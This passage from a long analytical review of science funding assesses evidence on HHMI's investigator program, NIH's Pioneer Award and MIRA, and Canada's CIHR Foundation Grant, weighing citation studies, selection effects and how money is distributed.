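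| Top 1% | +162% | +126% | +44% | +97% |

HHMI investigators have an advantage under every method, and it is largest for the most cited papers. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the group is small. The standard errors imply a range of about 23 to 215 percent for the 97 percent estimate, which is probably a poor choice for a single summary figure, and about 8 to 92 percent for the 44 percent estimate.

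For three years after appointment, HHMI investigators and the weighted prize winners published at about the same rate. The prize winners produced slightly more papers in the top 5 percent, but the difference could have been due to chance. The HHMI investigators moved ahead only after four to five years.

The theory predicts this, since people who try new things should do worse at first. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about the pattern, and the idea of a retooling period made sense to them. Some had waited until their first renewal to branch out, while others had moved at once to a new disease, model animal or discipline. But a delay of four or five years would also fit a simpler explanation, that scientists use a bigger budget to hire more people, who take a few years to publish.

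Azoulay and colleagues also compared each scientist's later papers with their earlier ones. They ranked papers by citations against others from the same year, and counted a paper as a hit if it ranked above the scientist's best earlier paper and as a flop if it ranked below the weakest. Their example is Iva Greenwald of Columbia University, whom HHMI appointed in 1994. Her most cited earlier paper was in the top percentile and her least cited was at the 52nd. After 1994 she had three hits and three flops, with the flops at the 32nd, 44th and 50th percentiles.

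HHMI investigators had more hits and more flops than NIH grantees. The study's summary figure is 35 percent more flops, with individual estimates ranging from 31 to 41 percent. Azoulay and colleagues consider this their best evidence that HHMI does more than pick winners, since selecting extraordinary scientists without changing how they work shouldn't lead to more failures.

The flops are weaker evidence than this suggests. Before any adjustment, scientists in both groups averaged about 3.5 flops each. The excess appears only after adjusting for factors such as career age and how bad each scientist's worst earlier paper was. HHMI investigators also published more papers overall, which by itself produces more hits and more flops. In the weighted comparison, they published 25 percent more papers, 43 percent more hits and 37 percent more flops, so the share of their papers that flopped was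 only about a tenth higher, well within the margin of error. A flop can also be an ordinary paper, as Greenwald's at the 50th percentile was, while a project that fails completely often produces no paper.

### Whether their research changed direction

More citations don't prove that scientists explored, so Azoulay and colleagues also looked at what the papers were about. The National Library of Medicine tags every biomedical paper with standard keywords. The team dated each keyword from its first appearance and treated a paper with younger keywords as more novel. By their preferred method, the keywords on HHMI investigators' papers were younger by 0.027.

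Ricón, on Nintil, calls this difference negligible, but he is almost certainly wrong to read it as 0.027 years, or about ten days. The study doesn't state the unit next to the estimate, but its main results come from models that express effects as proportions, which would make 0.027 about 2.7 percent. The reported standard error of 0.013 also suggests a proportion. Average keyword age differs by two or three years from one scientist to the next, so comparing 69 people with 348 would give a standard error of about 0.3 if the unit were years.

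Keywords in both groups were about 23 years old on average, so 2.7 percent is a little over seven months, which is still small at roughly a fifth of the normal spread between scientists. Ricón is also right that the plain difference-in-differences estimate isn't statistically significant. Before their appointment, HHMI investigators already had keywords about half a year younger than the prize winners'.

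The other sign of exploration is whether scientists changed topics. Of the keywords on HHMI investigators' later papers, 8.5 percent had appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4 percent for prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues describe the overlap as about 10 percent lower for HHMI investigators, though the difference between these raw averages is nearer 18 percent. They argue that HHMI investigators' extra money is less likely to explain results like this, because the results measure the direction of research and not its quantity. But a laboratory that publishes more papers will normally use more keywords, and that alone could reduce the share it has used before.

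A wider range of journals also cited HHMI investigators' work. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, 0.975 against 0.968 on an index from 0 to 1.

Between 2003 and 2008, NIH reviewers gave HHMI investigators' R01 applications an average score of 178, worse than the 162 for prize winners, on a scale from 100 (best) to 500 (worst). The regression estimate for the scores has a minus sign, which would mean that HHMI investigators scored better. The averages and the study's discussion indicate the opposite, so the sign is probably an error.

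Azoulay and colleagues conclude that NIH's review discourages exploration, because HHMI investigators received harsher scores on their NIH applications despite having a better citation record. They also suggest that investigators with HHMI funding may put less effort into their NIH applications. These investigators did write fewer applications, about 60 percent as many as the prize winners.

### Whether HHMI caused the difference

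Ricón thinks the study shows beyond doubt that HHMI investigators were more accomplished, but not why. He compares the problem to choosing fund managers. Suppose that among the 100 funds with the best returns over the past five years, a few have good managers and the rest were lucky, but their records look the same. Over the next five years, the good managers will keep doing well while the lucky ones fall back to average. Similarly, if HHMI's jury can recognize the good scientists, the weighted prize winners will include many who were lucky, and the HHMI investigators will pull ahead even if the funding has no effect.

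A made-up example shows how large a gap luck and selection could create. Suppose every HHMI investigator would publish eight top papers in the next decade with or without HHMI. Among prize winners with identical records, half would also publish eight, while the other half had been lucky and would publish four. The prize winners would average six, so the HHMI appointment would appear to raise output by a third even though it had no effect. To produce the whole 97 percent gap this way, nearly all the prize winners would have to fall to half their earlier rate, which seems unlikely. Luck and selection could more easily account for a gap of 44 percent.

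The two estimates differ in how they treat the productive years just before appointment. If those years were partly luck for both groups, HHMI investigators would have slowed down without the appointment too, and the weighted prize winners show by how much. In that case the 97 percent figure is the better one. If the jury instead picked people whose output was starting a lasting rise, both methods credit HHMI with some success that would have come anyway, and the weighted method credits it with more. Ricón writes that this method, the preferred one, is more exposed to earlier trends. Azoulay and colleagues adopted it to deal with those trends, and their graphs show the two groups moving together before appointment. But that doesn't rule out that the jury picked people who were about to do better, because Ricón's fund managers would also have moved together until someone chose between them.

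Ricón also criticizes the model that predicts who gets appointed. Its fit is only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. He bets that the unexplained part isn't random, since HHMI's jury could read papers and interview people, and he doubts that anyone could pick out the future investigators from a table of publications and grants. He suggests giving the model more information, for example by analyzing the text of each scientist's papers.

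The model's poor fit matters only if the jury used information that the model lacks and that also predicts success. If HHMI had chosen investigators at random, no model could have predicted its choices, and the comparison would have been excellent. But the jury very likely did use such information, since its members were leading scientists who had several more years of work to look at than the prize juries had.

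Azoulay and colleagues consider whether HHMI selected different kinds of scientists. They note that the two groups' earlier papers were about equally novel and drew citations from an equally wide range of journals, so the HHMI investigators weren't obviously more exploratory to begin with. They also argue that HHMI is unlikely to be better at spotting scientists who are eager to branch out, because the same kinds of people, and sometimes the same individuals, sit on its jury and the prize juries. These points are stronger evidence against selection for risk-taking than against selection for talent, and they accept that they can't rule out that HHMI's jury is skilled at finding people who would have pushed the frontier anyway.

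Ricón also estimates how much the gap grew. HHMI investigators had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1 percent as prize winners at the start and 2.65 times as many by the end of the study, a rise of 16 percent. That figure understates the change because the later totals include the earlier papers. For papers published after the start, the ratio is about 3.0.

### Money, prestige and who joins the laboratory

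Even if HHMI did cause the difference, it is hard to say which part of its support was responsible. HHMI funding differs from the R01 in length, tolerance of failure, freedom, money and selection. According to Nintil, HHMI also requires its investigators to spend 75 percent of their time on research, and the R01 has no such rule. HHMI investigators also get better feedback than R01 grantees.

Money is the most obvious rival explanation for the HHMI investigators' success. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that these investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. They reply that papers per dollar is a poor measure if original ideas are scarce, because extra money then can't buy many more of them. They also cite Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren's finding that winning an R01 does little to increase citations. If that were true of HHMI investigators, a bigger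 budget couldn't explain much of their success. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the finding to such an exceptional group, so it remains unclear how much of the success is due to money.

Scientists may also cite HHMI investigators more because of the prestige of the appointment. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) tested this by looking at papers that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them. The papers hadn't changed, so any jump in citations after the appointment must have come from the author's new status. The increase was small and brief.

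This makes it unlikely that prestige explains a near doubling of top papers. Prestige may still explain part of the increase, because its effect was larger when the quality of a paper was uncertain and when the scientist had been less well known. In MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, Azoulay said the effect was "much more pronounced" in such cases. Novel work is often hard to judge, so prestige may especially help the papers that the HHMI study uses as evidence of exploration. A test on old papers also can't show whether the HHMI title makes it easier to publish new ones in leading journals.

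HHMI might also attract more adventurous scientists, in which case its freedom would still be useful to them but wouldn't have made them adventurous. Azoulay and colleagues answer that scientists in the study couldn't apply, because universities had to nominate them. Ricón finds this less convincing, since a university that knows what HHMI likes will nominate creative people. The reply is also weaker for HHMI today, because scientists now apply directly.

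Sorting probably happens among students and junior researchers too. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 scientists who later won one of the five early-career prizes, or 1.1 each. The 393 prize winners trained 90, or 0.2 each. Azoulay and colleagues think that talented young people with a taste for exploration may seek out HHMI laboratories. Some of the extra top papers could then come from better trainees. This benefits the laboratory, but not science as a whole if the trainees would have done equally good work elsewhere.

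The study may underestimate the effect of HHMI funding because the two groups collaborated. Of the 73 investigators, 59 had written papers with at least one of the prize winners, and ten had worked with five or more. If working with an HHMI investigator improves a scientist's research, some of the benefit went to the comparison group.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that HHMI's incentives, rather than these alternatives, probably account for most of the difference. Their evidence supports only the more modest claim that HHMI chose excellent people, gave them money and time, and got more exceptional papers from them than similar scientists produced elsewhere. The study cannot separate the effects of patience or freedom from those of the budget or the jury's skill at picking talented scientists.

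They are more cautious about copying the program. They say the results aren't a criticism of NIH, and that nobody knows how easily, or at what cost, HHMI's approach could be expanded. HHMI considers only scientists of exceptional promise, so the same terms might do less for the much larger and more varied group that depends on NIH. Its reviews also take up elite scientists' time, and their feedback might get worse if they had to assess thousands of people.

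### HHMI's terms today

The program has changed since 1995. In 2018, HHMI raised the standard first term from five years to seven and promised 19 new investigators about $8 million each, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*. HHMI's current description of renewal doesn't distinguish between a first review and later ones, so it isn't clear whether first reviews are still as lenient as they were in the 1990s.

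Today's investigators are also further along in their careers. Most of the scientists in the study were close to a tenure decision, and some were still assistant professors. Scientists who fall short of HHMI's present seven-year minimum can apply to the Freeman Hrabowski Scholars program, which offers a five-year term that HHMI will renew once. Many scientists like those in the 1993 to 1995 group would therefore apply to a program with a ten-year limit.

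HHMI chose its 26 newest investigators from nearly 1,000 eligible applicants, according to GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work*, and now supports more than 250. It has decided to limit which universities are eligible, to spread its money more widely. Cory Miller, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Diego, told The Transmitter's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for investigator program* that he doubted this would change much because, in his view, the vast majority of investigators trained in an earlier investigator's laboratory. If he is right, the sorting of trainees that Azoulay and colleagues suspected also affects whom HHMI later selects.

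When Ricón reviewed the literature, more than 400 papers had cited the 2011 study, and he found none that tried to identify flaws in it. No published re-analysis seems to have appeared since. Azoulay and colleagues left open whether scientists keep exploring after they return to ordinary grants, although 28 of the 71 investigators they followed had left HHMI by the end of the second review. HHMI could also provide a better control group than the early-career prize winners used in the study, because its latest competition turned away more than 900 eligible scientists, some of whom came close to an appointment.

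## Two NIH awards that fund people: the Pioneer Award and MIRA

The NIH Director's Pioneer Award, NIH's closest equivalent to an HHMI appointment, gives a scientist with a bold idea five years of generous funding. NIH knows which finalists lost, so evaluators could compare them with the winners, which Azoulay and colleagues could not do for HHMI. The Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) replaces a scientist's project grants from one NIH institute with a single flexible grant. It offers more freedom but not much more money, and it is meant to spread funding more widely.

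### How the Pioneer Award works

NIH made the first Pioneer Awards in 2004. According to NIH slides on the award's origins, there were concerns that NIH's existing programs were too conservative to support high-risk, visionary research. The fullest account of the early years is *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012), which NIH commissioned from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research center in Washington. A Pioneer receives $500,000 a year in direct costs (money for the research itself, before the university's overhead), or $2.5 million over five years, and doesn't have to submit a budget. According to Nintil, Pioneers must spend half their time on the research, and the award can't run past five years.

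In the early years, NIH interviewed 22 to 25 applicants a year. Each gave a 15-minute talk and took questions from outside scientists, who sorted the finalists into three tiers. NIH's director, with help from advisers, then chose about half of the finalists as winners. Besides the tiers, officials considered what other money a scientist had and whether an R01 was likely to pay for the work.

The Pioneer Award is less purely person-based than HHMI's program, because reviewers judge an idea as well as the scientist's creativity and willingness to take risks. NIH prefers ideas that its ordinary reviewers would turn down. Capecchi's gene targeting would have been a natural candidate in 1980. After receiving the award, the scientist can adjust the project as needed, according to NIH's archived page *NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program*.

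### The comparison groups

Lal and colleagues counted the papers and citations of the 35 scientists who won Pioneer Awards between 2004 and 2006, up to the end of 2011, and compared these winners with four sets of scientists or grants.

| Comparison group | Size | What it has in common with the Pioneers | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer finalists who lost | 30 scientists | NIH interviewed them for the same award | Unknown later funding |
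| Matched R01 holders | 35 scientists | Similar topics, careers and universities | Smaller grants |
| HHMI investigators appointed in 2005 | 39 scientists | Flexible money for elite scientists | More money, younger scientists, fields not matched |
| Random R01 portfolios | 30 sets of 66 to 96 grants | Same total direct cost | Different scientists, universities and fields |

The matched R01 holders were the hardest group to find. NIH awarded 12,007 new R01s in those three years, and only 2 percent were worth $2.5 million or more. Lal and colleagues first looked for R01s about the size of a Pioneer Award and found 183, but about 85 percent of them were for clinical research, while Pioneers mostly do basic research. That would have left fewer than 30 grants to match with 35 Pioneers, so they stopped matching on size and used a text-analysis tool to find R01s on similar topics. From these they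 picked one per Pioneer, so that the two groups were alike in years since degree, prior NIH funding, early-career prizes and university rank.

The Pioneers and the comparison group had similar numbers of papers and citations before the award, even though the matching hadn't used those measures. But the Pioneers had more money, so any difference between the groups could come from the money, the freedom or the longer term.

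Citations are a poor measure of originality, so Lal and colleagues also recruited 94 experts to review each scientist's five best papers. The experts read 510 papers by the Pioneers, the matched R01 holders and the HHMI investigators, and rated each paper and each set of five for impact and innovation. (Ricón, on Nintil, gives the number of papers as 1,923, but that is the number of ratings.) Nobody told the experts which award had paid for the work, but they could see the authors and the journals.

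### Pioneers compared with similar scientists

Considering all the measures together, Ricón ranks Pioneers and HHMI investigators about equal at the top, followed by the Pioneer finalists, the matched R01 holders and the random R01s. The figures support most of this order.

| After the award | Pioneers | HHMI investigators | Finalists | Matched R01 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the top 0.5% of journals | 25% | 41% | 11% | 12% |
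| Papers with at least 86 citations | 10% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Scientists with a career h-index of 35 or more | 50% | 54% | 27% | 43% |

A scientist has an h-index of 35 if 35 of their papers have at least 35 citations each. The finalists did no better on these measures than the matched R01 holders, and the experts didn't rate the finalists' work, so there is little reason to rank the finalists above them.

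The finalists are the most interesting group because NIH had thought them good enough to interview. After the competition, they published about as many papers as the Pioneers, and their total citations per person were not detectably different. The Pioneers' advantage came from a small number of very highly cited papers and from publishing in better journals. This comparison may overstate how much the award helped. Ricón points out that the finalists had slightly fewer citations to begin with. Some finalists also probably lost because their ideas were safer, since NIH officials preferred ideas that an R01 was unlikely to pay for. Safer ideas should produce fewer very highly cited papers, with or without a Pioneer Award.

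The Pioneer Awards led to 518 papers and the matched R01s to 295, but after adjusting for grant size, there was no significant difference in papers or citations. The typical Pioneer paper was not cited more either, as half had at least 13 citations, compared with 56 percent of the matched R01 papers. However, several Pioneer papers had more than 400 citations, while no matched R01 paper had more than 281.

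Lal and colleagues had described two ways an award like this could succeed. It could make everyone's work a little more pioneering, or it could widen the range of results, with more breakthroughs and more failures. The citations look more like the second, as did the hits and flops of HHMI investigators. But a group with more papers will usually have a higher maximum citation count, even if its papers are no better on average. The Pioneers' lead in top papers could also come from a few laboratories, and Lal and colleagues themselves suggest that a small number of Pioneers may have been very successful. Their tests of differences between papers overstate statistical significance because they treat every paper as a separate observation. There were only 35 Pioneers, and papers from one laboratory tend to resemble each other.

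### What the experts thought

The experts clearly preferred the Pioneers' work to that of the matched R01 holders and rated the Pioneers' methods as more innovative. Ricón notes that the bottom quarter of Pioneers had ratings close to those of the top quarter of matched R01 holders. Judging by the experts' comments, the Pioneers varied a lot. One expert wrote that Stephen Quake's group had made its techniques "among the most powerful discovery tools of molecular and cellular biology." Another described a different Pioneer's papers as "typical studies that are using standard methods."

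The ratings depend more on money and prestige than they appear to. The experts read five papers per scientist, chosen from an average of about 15 for the Pioneers and about 8 for the matched R01 holders. The best five of 15 papers will usually be better than the best five of 8. Most Pioneers also picked their own papers, while NIH program officers or a formula picked those of the matched R01 holders. The experts gave higher ratings to papers from more prestigious journals, and the journals' names may have influenced them. However, Lal and colleagues found that matched R01 holders with bigger grants didn't get higher ratings, which suggests that money alone doesn't explain the gap.

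Ratings for innovation and impact were so closely correlated that they are hard to treat as separate findings. As an independent test of originality, Lal and colleagues used text analysis to see whether the Pioneers worked in areas with fewer similar papers, a possible sign of new territory. They found no difference among the Pioneers, the HHMI investigators and the R01 holders. The method was new and could miss original ideas described in similar wording, but the result gives little support to the claim that Pioneers explored more.

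HHMI investigators did at least as well as the Pioneers on nearly every measure. They published a median of 37 papers after their appointment, compared with 21.5 for the Pioneers. But Lal and colleagues estimated that HHMI's support was worth about $960,000 a year, including salary, while a Pioneer Award was worth $600,000. After including each scientist's other NIH grants, they found no significant difference in papers or citations per dollar, although the two programs differ in how long they last and how they choose people.

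The HHMI group may also look slightly better than it should. HHMI announced 43 appointments in 2005, but the evaluation covers only 39 investigators, all of whom HHMI renewed in 2010. If the other four are missing because they left or failed their reviews, the comparison leaves out some of HHMI's least successful choices.

### The same money spent on ordinary grants

A Pioneer Award costs about two and a half times as much as an average R01, so NIH could have funded more scientists with the same money. To see what those scientists would have produced, Lal and colleagues drew 30 random portfolios of new R01s, each with about $87.5 million in direct costs, the same as the 35 Pioneer Awards. The typical portfolio contained 86 grants.

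| Papers and citations in NIH's database, to the end of 2010 | 35 Pioneer Awards | 35 matched R01s | Typical random R01 portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $87.5 million | Less | About $87.5 million |
| Papers | 266 | 266 | 530 |
| Total citations | 5,031 | 4,293 | 5,757 |
| Citations to the median paper | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Citations needed to reach the portfolio's top 10% | 55 | 52 | 32 |
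| Papers in the top 1% of journals | 44% | 35% | 21% |

The random R01s produced twice as many papers and about 14 percent more citations. Lal and colleagues call the citation totals comparable, while Ricón concludes that the Pioneer Award is a less efficient use of money for producing citations. Both descriptions are fair, since the Pioneers' citation total was below most of the random portfolios but within their range.

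A funder that wants breakthroughs will care more about the most cited papers, and the Pioneers produced more of these than the random R01s for the same money. Ten percent of the Pioneers' papers had more than 55 citations, compared with 3 percent of papers from the random R01s. Among papers with citation data, that is roughly 21 highly cited papers for the Pioneers and 12 for a typical random portfolio. The matched R01s produced about 15 and cost less than either the Pioneers or the random portfolio.

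The matched R01s make it harder to credit the award itself for the Pioneers' success. These were ordinary project grants held by scientists who resembled Pioneers, and their typical papers did as well as the Pioneers' papers and far better than those from random R01s. Lal and colleagues conclude that the matched R01s probably beat the random ones because of differences in the scientists or their fields, not the type of grant. The same differences could explain much of the Pioneers' lead over the random R01s, so NIH may gain more from choosing strong scientists than from freeing them from a research plan.

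The paper counts also depend on the database. The 266 Pioneer papers come from an internal NIH database that stopped at the end of 2010, before the 2006 winners had finished their awards. When Lal and colleagues searched more widely and included 2011, they found 518 Pioneer papers but only 295 from the matched R01s. Pioneers tended to publish later than R01 holders, so an early cutoff lowers their count more, and the database may have missed some of their papers. If the random R01s had gained papers at the same rate as the matched R01s, a typical portfolio would have had about 590 papers, against 518 for the Pioneers. That is a rough guess, but it suggests that the R01s' two-to-one lead is probably overstated.

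Five years is also a short time to judge risky work. Lal and colleagues warn that people may not recognize transformative research for years or decades, and that later work may disprove some of what looks important now. Four years after his application, Capecchi showed that his method worked in cultured cells, but a citation count at that point would have missed most of its importance.

### Changing course, failing and doing the work anyway

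Ricón describes an earlier evaluation of the Pioneer Award that included interviews with 21 winners. Seven had changed what they planned to research, and six thought their project had failed. Ricón takes the failures as a good sign, because a program for risky research would not be funding much of it if no projects failed.

These interviews measure failure more directly than the flops in the HHMI study, but nobody asked R01 holders the same questions, so it isn't clear that Pioneers fail or change direction more often than other scientists. R01 holders may be less willing to admit changing direction, because they promised to carry out a specific project.

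The evaluators also found that about 80 percent of unsuccessful applicants had pursued at least part of their proposed research, and 24 percent had pursued all of it, using other grants or working without funding. This limits how much of the winners' research can be credited to the award. But the other three-quarters did less than they had proposed, and a scaled-down version of a risky project may leave out the riskiest part.

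Reviewers had expected some of this. In comments that Ricón quotes, one reviewer praised an investigator and the research question but judged the work "not obviously suited for, or requiring" a Pioneer Award. Another noted that an applicant already had an R01 application pending in the same area. NIH was trying to fund only research that wouldn't otherwise happen, and the 24 percent who did everything they had proposed suggest that reviewers were right about many of the applicants they rejected.

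### The trade that MIRA offers

MIRA (NIH code R35) comes from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of NIH that pays for much of its basic research. The Pioneer Award adds to a scientist's other grants, but MIRA winners agree to accept the award as their only research funding from NIGMS. In return, they don't have to stick to a list of specific aims. The award supports their whole NIGMS research program and lasts five years instead of the usual four.

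Wayne Wahls, a biochemist at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, describes the program's motto as "fund people, not projects" and sees the program as a way to spread money more widely. In *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* (2018), he argues that NIH concentrates its money too heavily. One percent of NIH-funded investigators receive 11 percent of its research project money, and the top 10 percent receive 40 percent. He cites figures suggesting that a first R01 of $200,000 a year in direct costs leads to about five papers on average, while a third R01 of the same size adds only about one.

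On those averages, moving a third grant to a scientist who has none would produce about four more papers for the same money. MIRA makes this kind of transfer within one institute, with the scientists' consent. A scientist who expected a single NIGMS grant loses little by accepting MIRA and gains a year of funding and more freedom, while one who might have won three gives up much more. The terms should therefore appeal most to scientists with modest budgets, and any study that compares MIRA holders with other grantees has to account for that.

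Wahls also relies on an NIH analysis of how much each extra dollar produces, measured in citations adjusted for field and year. An extra dollar produces the most when an investigator receives about $400,000 a year in total costs, including overhead. At half or twice that amount, it produces only about 25 to 40 percent as much. He proposes a minimum of $200,000 and a maximum of $800,000 per investigator, and calculates that these limits would free enough money to support about 10,500 more scientists at $400,000 each. In 2017, NIH announced a milder limit, equivalent to three R01s per person, and dropped it a month later.

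This is good evidence that NIH would get more papers and citations by spreading its money more evenly. However, the estimates compare scientists who differ in more than their funding. A laboratory may have a large budget because its work needs expensive equipment or animals, for example. According to Wahls, the pattern holds for elite investigators and for both human and animal research, which partly answers this objection. But an analysis of average returns reveals little about how to get the rare breakthroughs that the Pioneer Award was designed to produce.

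MIRA can also raise or lower a scientist's risk of losing funding. A scientist with several R01s can lose one and keep the laboratory running, but a MIRA puts all their NIGMS money in one award. Suppose a scientist has three R01s, each with a 30 percent chance of renewal (Ricón's starting figure), and the decisions are independent. The chance of losing all three is $0.7^3$, or about 34 percent. With a single MIRA that has an 80 percent chance of renewal, the chance of losing everything is 20 percent. If MIRA's renewal rate fell below about 66 percent, the scientist would be safer with the three R01s. In practice, scientists can resubmit failed R01 renewals and seek money elsewhere, which makes R01s somewhat safer than this example implies.

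### What happened to MIRA holders

The published outcomes used here come from *From improvised to intentional*, a summary by Williams, Gallagher and colleagues of a 2025 workshop on the careers of physician-scientists, doctors who also do research. At the workshop, Kimryn Rathmell, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, reviewed NIH's training and early-career programs. According to the summary, MIRA lowered the age at which scientists won their first independent award by one to two years and is associated with a renewal rate of nearly 80 percent.

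That renewal rate is close to HHMI's and far above Ricón's 30 percent for R01s. If it holds up, MIRA comes closer than the R01 to the commitment that Manso's model requires. But Williams and colleagues call it an "R01 renewal rate," which could mean that scientists renewed their MIRA or that they later won or renewed R01s. They also don't say which scientists the figure covers or how the same people would have done without MIRA. Scientists chose whether to apply and NIGMS chose among them, so the winners may have been more likely to keep their funding under any system.

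The age figure has a similar weakness. An institute can lower the age of its new grantees by funding more young applicants, whatever terms it gives them. Age and renewal are also measures of careers, and Williams and colleagues give no results for papers, citations or changes of research topic, which researchers have measured for the Pioneer Award and HHMI. A high renewal rate might mean that MIRA holders do excellent work, or that NIGMS is reluctant to close a laboratory that has no other grant from the institute.

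Williams and colleagues also report on the National Cancer Institute's version of the R37, which mainly gives some young scientists more time, up to two years on top of a five-year R01. These scientists were nearly 40 percent more likely to win a second R01, and about 35 percent had won one by the fourth year. But NIH staff choose them from R01 applicants with very good review scores, who would probably have won second grants more often anyway.

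The workshop's participants wanted longer, more flexible funding, and Williams and colleagues recommend making awards like these the norm. They also note drawbacks. Depending on the institute, R35 holders must commit at least 51 percent of their working time to the award, which is difficult for a doctor who sees patients. If their renewal application fails, they can't resubmit it, and moving back to R01s can leave a sudden gap in funding. HHMI softens this gap for its own investigators with two further years of support.

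### More money for a few, or more freedom for many

The two awards differ most in what they do for a scientist's budget.

| | Pioneer Award | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | The scientist and a bold idea | The scientist's overall research program |
| Direct costs | $500,000 a year | Up to $275,000 a year, according to Williams and colleagues |
| Length | Five years | Five years, renewable |
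| Other grants | Allowed | None from NIGMS |
| Required share of working time | Half | At least 51%, depending on the institute |

The $275,000 limit probably applies to new investigators, the group Williams and colleagues were most concerned with. One Pioneer Award would pay for nearly two MIRAs of that size. Wahls's rule of thumb is that each dollar of direct costs means about $1.50 in total, so a Pioneer Award comes to roughly $750,000 a year, nearly twice the amount at which he finds the best return. Pioneers can also hold other NIH grants, and a few in the evaluation were HHMI investigators as well.

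The case for the Pioneer Award therefore depends on a few exceptional scientists making discoveries that others would not, even if each dollar buys fewer papers. The evaluation gives this some support, since the Pioneers produced more very highly cited papers than the same money did through random R01s. But elite scientists with smaller, ordinary R01s produced nearly as many, so the evaluation doesn't show that the Pioneers needed so much money or freedom.

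MIRA could provide a cleaner test of the value of freedom than the Pioneer Award, which adds money and a longer term as well as flexibility. MIRA mainly removes the fixed aims and extends the grant by a year, so if scientists did better work after moving to it from R01s without more money, freedom would be a more plausible cause. A study would have to compare the papers of MIRA holders with those of similar scientists who applied and lost, and ideally NIGMS would choose at random among applicants with nearly equal scores. Even then, the result would apply only to scientists willing to rely on one institute for one grant.

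The two awards are for different groups of scientists, so comparing them directly would be a mistake. The Pioneer Award went to 35 scientists in its first three years, chosen for their boldness. MIRA is meant for scientists who do solid research and want to write fewer applications. A funder could reasonably want both, but it would judge the Pioneer Award by its few best results and MIRA by the output of all its recipients.

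### The awards today

The Pioneer Award has continued beyond the experiment that started it. In 2012, NIH expected to keep the award in the director's office but planned to use its central Common Fund to pay for only the first year of each new award. The institutes would share or cover the rest. One reason NIH wanted the evaluation was that this plan would have made the institutes partly responsible for projects that the director's office had chosen.

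The Pioneer Award is now part of NIH's High-Risk, High-Reward Research program, according to a copy of the call for applications, NJIT's *NIH Director's Pioneer Award (DP1 Clinical Trial Optional)*. Unsuccessful applicants can submit a new application, but it can't mention the earlier one. A 2026 fiscal year listing on a commercial grant-search site, Granted AI's *NIH Director's Pioneer Award*, describes the award as open to scientists at every career stage who have outstanding records of creativity and want to pursue new research directions. It is therefore a poor fit for someone who only wants more money for their present work.

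NIGMS's model has spread to other parts of NIH. The National Cancer Institute, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke also offer R35 awards, according to Williams and colleagues, although most of NIH's 27 institutes and centers do not. Williams and colleagues argued for expanding these awards while federal research funding was being disrupted and many medical schools were trying to protect their young researchers from budget changes. Longer awards could give those researchers some security, but they also commit more of an institute's future budget, leaving less for new applicants if that budget shrinks.

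## National schemes for funding people in Canada and Australia

MIRA is a flexible award within a public agency, but Canada and Australia made person-based funding a large part of their national systems. In each country, the main public funder of health research put at least 40 percent of a major competitive funding budget into grants that panels awarded largely on a scientist's record. Canada closed its scheme after five competitions, while Australia still runs its own but has changed the rules to stop most of the money going to men.

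### How Canada's Foundation Grant worked

The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR) spends about C$1 billion a year. Until 2014, scientists who wanted money for their own ideas applied mainly to its Open Operating Grants Program. The share of applications it funded fell from 22 percent in 2006–07 to 15 percent in 2013–14. According to CIHR's *Operating Support Program Evaluation* (2023), an international panel advised the agency in 2011 to give its leading investigators larger, longer grants. CIHR also wanted scientists to spend less time writing and reviewing applications.

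The Canadian Institutes of Health Research split its old grant program in two. The Project Grant pays for research with a specific purpose and a defined endpoint. The Foundation Grant supported a scientist's whole program of research for five or seven years and allowed new lines of inquiry.

Foundation applicants went through two stages. In the first, reviewers based 75 percent of the score on the applicant's leadership, productivity and contributions, and 25 percent on a one-page summary of the planned research. Only applicants who passed wrote a detailed proposal. Project Grant reviewers based 75 percent of the score on ideas and methods, and 25 percent on the team's expertise, experience and resources.

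In the last competition, 28 scientists won an average of $2.9 million each over seven years, according to CIHR's *Foundation Grant: 2018-2019 competition results*. That is about $415,000 a year, more than three times the yearly value of an average grant under the old program. The difference was smaller for scientists who had held several of the old grants at once.

CIHR first reserved $200 million for the Foundation Grant, or 45 percent of its budget for research proposed by investigators. In February 2017, an expert panel called this share "ambitious and too high at this stage." That July, CIHR cut it to 22 percent, or $125 million, and moved the other $75 million to Project Grants. It also barred early-career investigators from applying because it had decided that they didn't fit the program's purpose.

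### Why CIHR closed the scheme

In April 2019, CIHR's president, Michael Strong, announced that the Foundation Grant competition then under way would be the last. In his *Message from the President* (2019), he wrote that the scheme had supported outstanding research but had distributed money in ways CIHR hadn't intended. CIHR's *Key considerations for sunsetting the Foundation Grant program* gives the figures for 2014 to 2018.

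| Share of each group | Foundation applicants | Foundation grant holders | Project and earlier open grant applicants | Project and earlier open grant holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (Foundation figures before CIHR stepped in) | 33.8% | 25.8% | 34.2% | 33.9% |
| Scientists outside the U15, a group of large research universities | 9.7% | 2.1% | 11.5% | 9.2% |
| Biomedical researchers | 60.3% | 69.9% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
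| Clinical researchers | 18.5% | 11.5% | 18.3% | 16.4% |

The widest gap was between institutions. An applicant from outside the U15 was about a fifth as likely as one from inside it to win a Foundation Grant, but nearly four-fifths as likely to win in the project competitions. These figures don't adjust for the strength of the applications, so some of the gap may exist because scientists at large universities are better equipped. But that advantage probably wouldn't matter so much more in the Foundation competition unless judging the person magnified it. Foundation winners were also clearly older than the people who applied.

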